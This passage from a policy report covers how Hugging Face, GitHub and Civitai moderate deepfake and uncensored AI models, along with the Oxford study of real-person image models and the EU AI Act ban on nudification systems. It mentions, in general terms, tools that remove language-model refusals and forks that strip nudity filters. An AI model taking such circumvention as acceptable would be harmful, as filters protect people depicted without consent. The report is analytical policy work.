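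That inquiry concerns competition, but the sale could also affect moderation. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, too many for its staff to examine by hand, and Nvidia could afford better tools and more moderators. Nvidia also sells the chips that run open models, which gives it a reason to keep popular models available regardless of which requests they refuse.

### GitHub

GitHub proposed a rule on deepfake tools in April 2024 and gave the public 30 days to comment. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* covered projects that "are designed for, encourage, promote, support, or suggest" using synthetic media for nonconsensual intimate images or disinformation. GitHub based its approach on its malware rule, which bans actively harmful projects but allows code with both good and bad uses if it is shared for security research.

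In GitHub's public discussion, *Add Policy on Synthetic and Manipulated Media Tools*, one commenter asked whether Stable Diffusion, the AUTOMATIC1111 front-end and ComfyUI would have to be removed, since people commonly use all three to make deepfakes. The commenter objected that exempting general-purpose tools would make the rule largely ineffective. A GitHub employee replied that such tools could stay. Another commenter worried that a banned tool could market itself as something else.

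A third commenter asked about uncensored language models. GitHub answered that it would generally allow them, along with code for removing refusals, for research purposes such as studying bias. It would ban them only if they were specifically for intimate fakes or disinformation. Under this answer, GitHub could host a program like Heretic, which has no stated harmful purpose.

The hardest case in the discussion was DeepFaceLab, a well-known face-swap program. Its author, iperov, wrote that GitHub would remove the project within three days. GitHub's staff replied that they did not want to drive out this kind of research. They offered more time and asked for "a few modifications", and the support team told iperov to delete the links to a large website for sexual deepfakes. iperov protested that the links led only to the site's forum.

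So GitHub objected to the project's page but was willing to keep the code. Deleting a link doesn't change what a program can do, but this link took newcomers straight from the tool to a community that could teach them to make sexual deepfakes. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation, an American campaign group, listed GitHub among the ten largest sources of visitors to the community's site.

GitHub has since rewritten the rule. GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* now names large language models as well as media tools. It covers child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda and nonconsensual intimate images, but no longer lists disinformation. GitHub judges each project in context, including its settings, its marketing, the sites it links to and the help its maintainers give users. Because of those last two factors, the rule would cover a face-swap program with a harmless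 README if its support channel were full of advice on making pornography.

GitHub's rules are also the reason ReActor has a nudity detector. If GitHub had permanently deleted the project, ReActor's users might have looked for unfiltered copies.

There is less evidence about outright removals. The National Center on Sexual Exploitation's *An Ecosystem of Exploitation* reports that several repositories, including DeepFaceLab, were gone by October 2024 because of the new rule, but it does not say who took DeepFaceLab down. The group had been campaigning against GitHub and partly credits that pressure for the rule. It also says the rule was introduced quietly, which is a little unfair because there had been a public consultation.

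The same group collected evidence that banned code comes back. In 2019, GitHub said it would ban DeepNude, a program that made nude pictures from photographs of clothed women, and any copies of it. A search for "deepnude" on GitHub still returned 54 repositories in May 2023 and 68 in February 2024. The group also found that the original code was still available. Such search results can include detectors, abandoned projects and empty pages, so 68 is not a count of working programs. Both searches predate the 2024 rule, so they show only that the earlier ban had not kept copies off the site.

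### Civitai and the Oxford study

Civitai's rules changed most. *Deepfakes on Demand*, by Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) of the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the best evidence of what the site contained beforehand. The study counted the image models that anyone could download to make pictures of a particular real person. It classed all of them as deepfake models, including those not advertised for sexual pictures.

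In the first part of the study, the researchers collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". There were 34,439, and people had downloaded them 14.9 million times since the site's launch in November 2022, an average of about 430 downloads per model. Four-fifths were LoRAs. Some uploaders reported training theirs on as few as 20 pictures of the person, and according to one tutorial, a LoRA could be finished in 15 minutes on a good home graphics card.

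The tag also covered less famous people. More than a thousand of the models also carried an Instagram tag, and one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 followers there. Downloads were spread across many models. The 100 most popular had about 1.4 million downloads combined, less than a tenth of the total, and 97 of them depicted women. Removing only models of the most famous people would therefore have left most of the activity in place.

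For the second part, the researchers searched Civitai and Hugging Face for variants of Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' Flux. They left out rarely downloaded variants and plain copies, then read the names and descriptions of the remaining 15,349 and labelled each by hand.

| | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Variants examined | 5,158 | 10,191 |
| Made to depict a real person | 197 (3.8%) | 1,884 (18.5%) |
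| Share of Stable Diffusion variants that depict a real person | 0.3% | 11% |
| Share of Flux variants that depict a real person | 14.5% | 35% |

About 96% of the variants that depicted real people were of women. Uploads of "Celebrity" models jumped in August 2024, when Flux came out, and by December such models made up 44% of new Flux LoRAs on Civitai.

Hawkins and colleagues did not run any of the models because they did not want to create deepfakes, so they could not measure how many would produce convincing nudes. About 15% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", but only 77 had "nude" and 46 had "nsfw". The researchers suspect that some uploaders hid the purpose of their models to comply with the site's rules. The study also relies on uploaders to tag their models correctly, and it could not include privately shared models. Download counts don't show how people used the files,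 and one person may download many of them.

Civitai's rules at the time banned sexual or suggestive pictures of real people, but they did not clearly ban models that could make them. An uploader could publish a model of an actress with a few modest sample pictures, and anyone could download it and make nude images of her on their own computer. People could ask the site to remove their likeness, but this helped a film star with a lawyer more than someone with a few thousand followers, who might never hear about the model.

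Civitai was much better at enforcing its ban on photorealistic depictions of minors, and the researchers found no model made to produce them. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material and removing another five to ten models a month. By contrast, all 197 of the variants found on Hugging Face probably broke its rules, because its policy already banned content published without the consent of the people it depicted.

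In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would remove every model of an identifiable real person. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* attributes the change to pressure from payment processors, the companies that handle card payments for websites. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) had published their study less than three weeks before the announcement. In *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators*, they welcomed the decision and noted that it matched their recommendations.

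Payment companies have a strong hold over a site like Civitai, which sells a virtual currency called Buzz that users spend or give to one another as tips. Uploaders of "Celebrity" models had received tips worth only about $1,500 in total. Civitai presumably also earned something from the visitors these models attracted, but if it could no longer accept cards, it would lose income from everyone, including people who only made landscapes. A payment company can also refuse to do business with the site without proving that a model is illegal.

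That makes payment companies effective, but they are not accountable to the people affected. They can press a host to remove lawful sexual art as easily as abusive models, and an uploader whose work is removed has no contract with them and nowhere to appeal. GitHub gave developers far more say by taking public comments for a month, though the resulting rule was narrower.

### What leads to a removal

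| | Hugging Face | GitHub | Civitai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test in the rules | A file's design, and the consent of people it depicts | What a project is designed for or encourages | Since May 2025, whether a model depicts an identifiable person |
| What came before known removals | Links from journalists; in some cases no public explanation | A campaign and a new written rule | Pressure from payment companies |
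| What usually stays | Uncensored variants with no stated harmful purpose | General-purpose tools and programs that remove refusals | Models that do not depict a particular person |

A moderator can apply a test based on stated purpose in seconds by reading a model's name and description. The test also protects a researcher who publishes a dangerous model and explains why. But it relies on uploaders to be honest, and an honest label can get a model removed when the same weights might have stayed online without it.

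Hosts could instead run each model to test what it can do, but almost any capable image generator can make a nude and almost any good programming model can help write malware. A strict test would therefore remove a large part of each site. Civitai's rule avoids this by covering only one capability, making pictures of a particular real person. A moderator can usually recognise such a model from its name and samples, and people rarely need to publish one without first asking the person it depicts. But the rule would also remove a model for making satirical cartoons of a president, which many people would consider fair comment.

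Moderators who rely on complaints spend their time on files that somebody objects to. But the people with the most at stake are the least likely to find those files, and so far reporters have done much of the searching on their behalf.

### Displacement and research

The usual objection to removals is that people will go elsewhere. Some did after Civitai's ban. By July 2025, users had put more than 5,000 of the banned models on Hugging Face, where the Oxford researchers had found 197 popular ones the previous winter. Comparing this with the number removed gives a rough idea of how much of Civitai's collection moved. The site had 34,439 "Celebrity" models at the end of 2024 and gained almost 2,400 in December alone. If uploads continued at that rate for five months, then by the time of the ban it had about:

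34,439 + 5 × 2,400 ≈ 46,400

The 5,000 models on Hugging Face, the most obvious alternative, would be about 11% of these, so roughly nine in ten had not reappeared there within about two months. More probably survived on smaller sites or in private collections, and people kept the copies they had already downloaded, as they could with Triangle104's uncensored models. The ban also removed Civitai's searchable tag, which had let a visitor browse tens of thousands of real people in one place.

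Fewer removed models would reappear on other sites if hosts enforced similar rules. Hugging Face's policy already covered the re-uploaded models. The company could have compared new files with those Civitai had removed if the two had shared a list of file fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from each file's contents. An uploader can defeat exact matching by changing the file slightly, but many people who re-upload someone else's model would not bother.

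Hawkins and colleagues suggest that hosts ban repeat offenders and require proof of consent before accepting a model of a real person. Bans would help only to a point, since the most active uploader of "Celebrity" models uploaded fewer than 3% of them, and half of the 2,804 uploaders shared just one. A consent requirement would apply to every uploader, but hosts would need a way to detect forged consent.

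The objection that bans hurt research deserves more weight. iperov warned GitHub that bans would push developers underground and leave nothing to train deepfake detectors on, and threatened to offer a new face-swap method only to "VIP customers". People who build detectors do need realistic fakes, and outsiders can find flaws in public code. The Oxford study depended on Civitai's public listings. After a ban, the same researchers would find it much harder to count what people share in private groups.

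These arguments support keeping general tools and published methods available. They are much weaker for a finished model of one named woman, since developers can train a detector on fakes of people who agreed to take part. The balance is less clear for uncensored language models. Security researchers and people studying how refusals work may need one, but a host could limit downloads to people who explain their purpose. The surviving GLM-5.3 variant has conditions of access, but its uploader set them and has little reason to turn anyone away.

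The effectiveness of a ban on models of real people also depends on how people make the fakes. In 2024, someone who wanted a convincing deepfake often looked for a LoRA of the person, which a host could find and delete. The image editors in the 2026 audit of demo apps needed only one uploaded photograph. Such an editor depicts no particular person until someone uses it, so its name and samples would not reveal a problem. A host would have to test it with a picture of a person.

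## The EU ban on nudification systems and open-source software

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned image editors that predictably undress people in uploaded photographs and lack adequate safeguards. The ban applies even if an editor has a harmless name and description and its developers intended something else. It is part of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and an open-source licence does not exempt a program from the ban.

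The EU added the ban through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces. The regulation begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that give the legislators' reasons. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that courts and authorities use recitals to interpret the articles, although recitals do not bind anyone on their own. Recital 12 contains most of the detail that matters to software developers.

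### What the ban covers

Article 5 of the AI Act lists prohibited practices. The new point (ba) covers AI systems that generate or alter realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent. Point (bb) covers systems that generate or alter child sexual abuse material, including wholly synthetic material. It allows activities that national law permits, such as police investigations and tests of whether a system complies with the ban.

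Recital 12's list of intimate parts includes exposed buttocks and female breasts. A realistic picture of a woman in underwear falls outside the ban if it reveals none of the listed parts and shows no explicit activity. Soares (2026), in *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers, but Enforcement Remains Unclear*, reports that fake pictures of Italy's prime minister, Giorgia Meloni, in lingerie had brought the subject back into the news before the vote. The ban probably does not cover tools that can make only pictures like those. The researcher Silvia Semenzin gave Soares another example, AI pictures of Muslim women without their hijabs, which some of the women may experience as a serious violation.

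The wording also seems to leave a gap for face swaps. Article 5(1b) excludes systems that alter material without exposing more of any depicted intimate parts or changing the nature of any depicted sexual activity. A program that puts a woman's face on a performer in a pornographic video does neither, at least with respect to the performer.

A court would probably reject that reading. The woman was not in the original video, so the swap generates a new depiction of her. The changes the recital excludes are much more innocent, such as a different background, an added heading or better contrast. The recital also states that the depiction need not match the person's real appearance, so it should not matter that the body is someone else's.

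### The test for developers

A developer may not release a system whose intended purpose is to make the prohibited material. Under Article 5(1a), the ban also applies to a system with another purpose if all of the following are true:

- The prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the system's design, training, architecture, capabilities or features.
- Users can get that outcome without significant technical modification.
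- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent the outcome reliably and to correct misuse that someone observes or reports.

One chance result is therefore not enough for the ban to apply. Recital 12 adds that the ban should not stop developers from building systems that can generate or edit pictures in general.

The safeguards suggested in the recital include cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, adding filters, detecting abuse, setting up a complaints procedure and imposing "usage restrictions". A licence term might count as a usage restriction, but it is unlikely to be enough alone.

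According to the recital, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" it, which is a higher standard if taken literally. Stable Diffusion's 2022 safety checker might fail both standards, since it often missed explicit pictures in one test.

A system intended for making intimate pictures of real people also needs a reliable way to collect and demonstrate their consent. The disclaimers in roop and its forks tell users to get permission, but they would probably not meet this requirement because the person depicted never confirms anything.

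The rule for users is narrower. They break it only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material, so someone who gets an explicit picture by accident does not break it.

### Models, systems and private users

The ban applies to AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from AI models. According to a recital in the original 2024 Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. For example, a file of weights is a model, which becomes part of a system when someone builds it into a working image editor.

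Under the Act, the responsible developer is the "provider", meaning a person or organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name or trademark. This applies whether or not users pay, so a volunteer can be a provider. However, "placing on the market" means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity.

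A company that gives away a program to attract customers is acting commercially, while a student who posts a weekend project probably isn't. Many community projects are somewhere in between. FaceFusion's code is free, but its ready-made installers cost money, so at least the installers look commercial. A project that accepts donations is harder to classify, and no court appears to have decided when a volunteer AI project counts as commercial.

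The definition of "putting into service" has no such commercial condition. The term means supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for the provider's own use. But the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for personal, non-professional purposes, and that probably describes most people who download a face-swap program. A regulator might therefore struggle to apply either term to a hobbyist who gives software to other hobbyists.

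Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences from much of the Act, but not if they fall under Article 5. The 2026 regulation changed other parts of Article 2 but not this paragraph.

It also left unchanged Article 2(10), which exempts individuals from deployers' duties during a "purely personal non-professional activity". Someone who makes a fake nude of a colleague at home may therefore not be breaching the AI Act. A regulator could argue that abusing another person is not purely personal, but the text does not settle the point. Criminal law can still apply, and a separate EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such fakes and then sharing them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

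### The test applied to four releases

In this invented example, a developer publishes Heron, an open-weight model that edits photographs and will undress the people in them on request. A company puts Heron into a free front-end called Easel and sells technical support for Easel, so Easel's release is clearly commercial. The table shows how the ban would probably apply.

| Release | Probable result | Settled by the articles | Explained in the recitals | Open to interpretation |
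|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heron's weights alone | Outside the ban | Article 5 covers systems | A model needs further components to become a system | Whether sample code makes the release a system |
| Easel with a filter on | Allowed, if the filter works well | Adequate safeguards keep a general-purpose editor legal | Easy, foreseeable ways around a filter count against it | Whether a filter is adequate if users can switch it off |
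| Easel without a filter | Banned, unless Easel has other adequate safeguards | The developer's good intentions are not enough | Filtering is one of several possible safeguards | How the test applies to a front-end supplied without a model |
| A fork that removed Easel's filter | Banned, if its release is commercial | An open-source licence is no defence | Duties to correct misuse depend on how the software was released | Whether Easel's maintainers share responsibility |

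The European Commission published draft guidelines on the ban the day it took effect and invited comments until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. The final version is unlikely to settle every case, because the Commission describes its earlier guidelines on prohibited practices as non-binding and the EU's Court of Justice has the last word on what the Act means.

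The ban doesn't cover Heron's developer for releasing only the weights, even though Heron enables Easel to undress people. If the developer also runs an online demo, the demo is a system and has to pass the test. By the same reasoning, most LoRAs of real people are probably outside the ban, since a LoRA does nothing by itself.

In *Addition to the AI Act*, published in April 2026, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann, policy specialists at the human rights organisation AlgorithmWatch, called for safeguards in general-purpose models as well as in systems. The final text mentions a system's training but makes the system's provider responsible. A front-end maintainer may therefore have to compensate for a decision that the model's developer made.

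For a front-end with a filter, such as Easel, both the quality of the filter and the effort needed to avoid it matter. Under Recital 12, circumvention counts if it is foreseeable and takes no significant technical modification. Unticking a box requires no such modification, but editing the source code is harder to classify because it is trivial for a programmer and too difficult for many other users.

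FaceFusion has no setting for turning its filter off, so it is in a stronger position under the ban than Deep-Live-Cam or ReActor UI, whose filters are optional. The ban gives maintainers a reason to remove the option to turn filters off, even for adults who want to edit pictures of themselves.

**A front-end without a filter.** Heron produces convincing nude images of people on request. If its training had left it unable to do so, Easel might not need a filter, since the prohibited result would not be reproducible. Most of the models behind leading demo apps also produced such images in AI Forensics' test, and the developer of one of these apps can hardly call the result unforeseeable.

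ComfyUI's maintainers would have a better argument, because users choose their own models and connect the steps themselves, and the program cannot generate anything without a model. The argument is weaker if a front-end offers to download a particular model and provides ready-made steps for editing images of people.

Anyone who publishes a fork under a new name is the provider of a separate system. If the fork's page advertises undressing people, that intended purpose is enough to bring the fork under the ban. If the page only promises "no censorship", a regulator would have to show that the prohibited pictures are foreseeable and reproducible, which should be easy with a model like Heron.

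Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted whoever removed the protection to be liable, not the original provider. The Act has an express rule of this kind for high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring, but the new ban does not. Easel's maintainers would probably be safe anyway, because a regulator has to judge their system with its filter in place. If someone reports a way around that filter, recital 12 calls only for corrections that are reasonable for the kind of release, and it mentions open source. The maintainers can make corrections in the next version of Easel but not in someone else's fork.

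### Fines and missing enforcers

A company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €140,000, and a large company with a turnover of €1 billion could pay up to €70 million. It is unclear how the limit would work for a volunteer with no turnover.

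National authorities can also demand source code and order a provider to correct a system, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. Anyone who believes a provider has broken the rules can complain to these authorities.

National authorities matter more for community software than the Commission's AI Office does. The AI Office supervises systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group of companies made both, as well as systems built into the largest online platforms. A volunteer front-end that runs somebody else's model normally falls under a national authority, and many countries were late in setting one up.

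Member states had to name their authorities by August 2025. Soares counted only eight that had done so by June 2026. That month, the Future of Life Institute's tracker rated the status of appointments as clear in nine countries, partly clear in 12 and unclear in six. The two counts use different criteria, but by either one, most of the EU was not ready six months before the ban. Some countries have probably named their authorities since then.

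An authority may also lack the power to act. Sadia Berdaï of Luxembourg's data protection authority told Soares that it could not enforce the AI Act until Luxembourg passed its own law. Berdaï named Denmark as one of the few countries with such a law, but B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported in August that Denmark had not yet appointed its supervisor. Ireland, where Google and Meta have their European headquarters, opened its AI Office only about five months before the ban.

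On the first afternoon of the ban, nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ten sites had received more than 38 million visits worldwide in October, over six million of them from the EU. The only one that appeared gone was governed by Estonian law. A single day is too short to judge a ban, but these were the easy cases because the sites exist to digitally undress people, so nobody has to debate what counts as an adequate filter. Köver (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, describes a service that asks only for an email address and provides the first few pictures for free.

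The Commission began by asking companies that lead people to such services what they were doing about nudification apps. It used a different law, the Digital Services Act, to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta. The Commission did not mention Hugging Face, GitHub or Civitai in its announcement.

Community projects will be harder to pursue than companies. The AI Act covers providers outside the EU if they place a system on the EU market, but some maintainers are known only by a username, which makes them hard to fine. GitHub got ReActor to add a nudity detector without a lawsuit, so regulators may get better results by asking the host to act than by fining the maintainer.

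### Is the standard too vague?

Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's negotiators, called the measure "an outright ban" in the Parliament's press release *AI Act*, but Berdaï told Soares that it was "not a strict prohibition". The measure bans websites built to undress people outright, while whether an ordinary image editor is legal depends on its safeguards.

The maintainer of an ordinary editor could reasonably find the test vague, because the text does not give an acceptable error rate, name a filter that is good enough or define a "significant" modification. A large company can ask its lawyers and keep records of its tests, but a volunteer may decide it is safest to stop offering the program in the EU, even if its filter would have passed. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann supported the ban but warned about overregulation of open-source AI for similar reasons.

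Markéta Gregorová, another of Parliament's negotiators, expected the cost to be minimal because most AI providers already had safeguards. That may be true of the companies that run large online services, but AI Forensics found signs of a filter in very few of the Hugging Face demo apps it reviewed.

A flexible test has advantages, because a fixed list of approved filters would soon be out of date and a rule strict enough for a popular phone app could be unreasonable for a research tool with 20 users. The Commission could keep this flexibility and still remove much of the doubt by naming a few free filters in its final guidelines that small projects may rely on. If the guidelines also included a standard set of test pictures and an acceptable failure rate, a volunteer could check a program in an afternoon.

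The vagueness also affects victims. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate, told Soares that requiring the person to be identifiable makes protection harder to get, and that people disagree about what is intimate. Semenzin wants anyone who makes or shares a picture to have to prove consent, so that the person depicted does not have to prove its absence.

### Modified models and product liability

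The AI Act has separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, such as documenting how they made the model. Someone who modifies such a model can also become a provider, particularly if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to 2025 guidelines described in CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

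Very few modifiers come close. Suppose Alder trained its chat model Wren on 10 trillion tokens, and a modifier trains it further on 100 million. When the size of the model stays the same, the computing power is roughly proportional to the number of tokens:

100 million ÷ 10 trillion = 0.001%

The modifier would have to use more than 3.3 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Removing a model's refusals takes little computing power compared with training it, so the makers of uncensored variants will almost never become providers this way. The threshold measures the computing power used to modify a model, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is.

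Open-source providers are exempt from some of the duties if they make no money from the model and publish its weights, architecture and usage information. The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training takes more than 10²⁵ calculations, according to a copy of the guidelines published by PPC Land (2025). Using the simplest estimate, six calculations per weight for each token, Wren's training took about 5 × 10²³ calculations, a twentieth of the threshold.

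The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, so a person harmed by a defective program can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

If a volunteer publishes an image filter and a company builds it into a paid photo app, the company, not the volunteer, can be liable for the filter's defects. Software also counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility.

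The directive may not help many victims of fake nudes. It covers medically recognised psychological harm, but not an invasion of privacy alone. The victim also has to show that the app was defective, and a court might not see a missing filter as a defect in a general-purpose editor.

### The British and American approaches

The UK government's Crime and Policing Bill would make it a crime to possess, make, adapt or supply a tool for creating child abuse imagery, with up to five years in prison. The bill was introduced in February 2025 and was still before Parliament at the end of that year.

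The British offence covered anything "made or adapted" for producing these images, including programs and other electronic information. This is broad enough to include a file of weights or a LoRA, which the EU ban on systems probably misses. The offence also has no commercial condition, so a hobbyist could commit it, as could someone who only keeps the file at home. But a general-purpose front-end without a filter would fall outside it, because nobody made or adapted the software for that purpose. The British approach is therefore more lenient than the EU ban towards maintainers who neglect safeguards, though it is stricter towards people who build or own abusive tools.

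The US Take It Down Act, which became law in May 2025, restricts publishing intimate images rather than the tools used to make them. Under the Act, it is a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of an identifiable person without consent, or to threaten to do so, and this includes realistic fakes. The Act also gave online platforms until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for removing such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal requirement.

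A woman who finds a fake nude of herself on a covered platform can therefore have it taken down without knowing which program made it. But the Act does not require the program's maintainers to add a filter. Nor does someone commit the new offence by making a fake without sharing it or threatening to share it. If she finds a LoRA of herself on a site like Civitai, the removal duty probably covers explicit sample pictures on the page but not the LoRA, because a file of weights is not an image. Tech Jacks Solutions treats the EU, British and American rules as separate duties that apply together, so a company that offers an image editor and a public gallery in both the EU and the US may need a filter for the editor and a removal process for the gallery.
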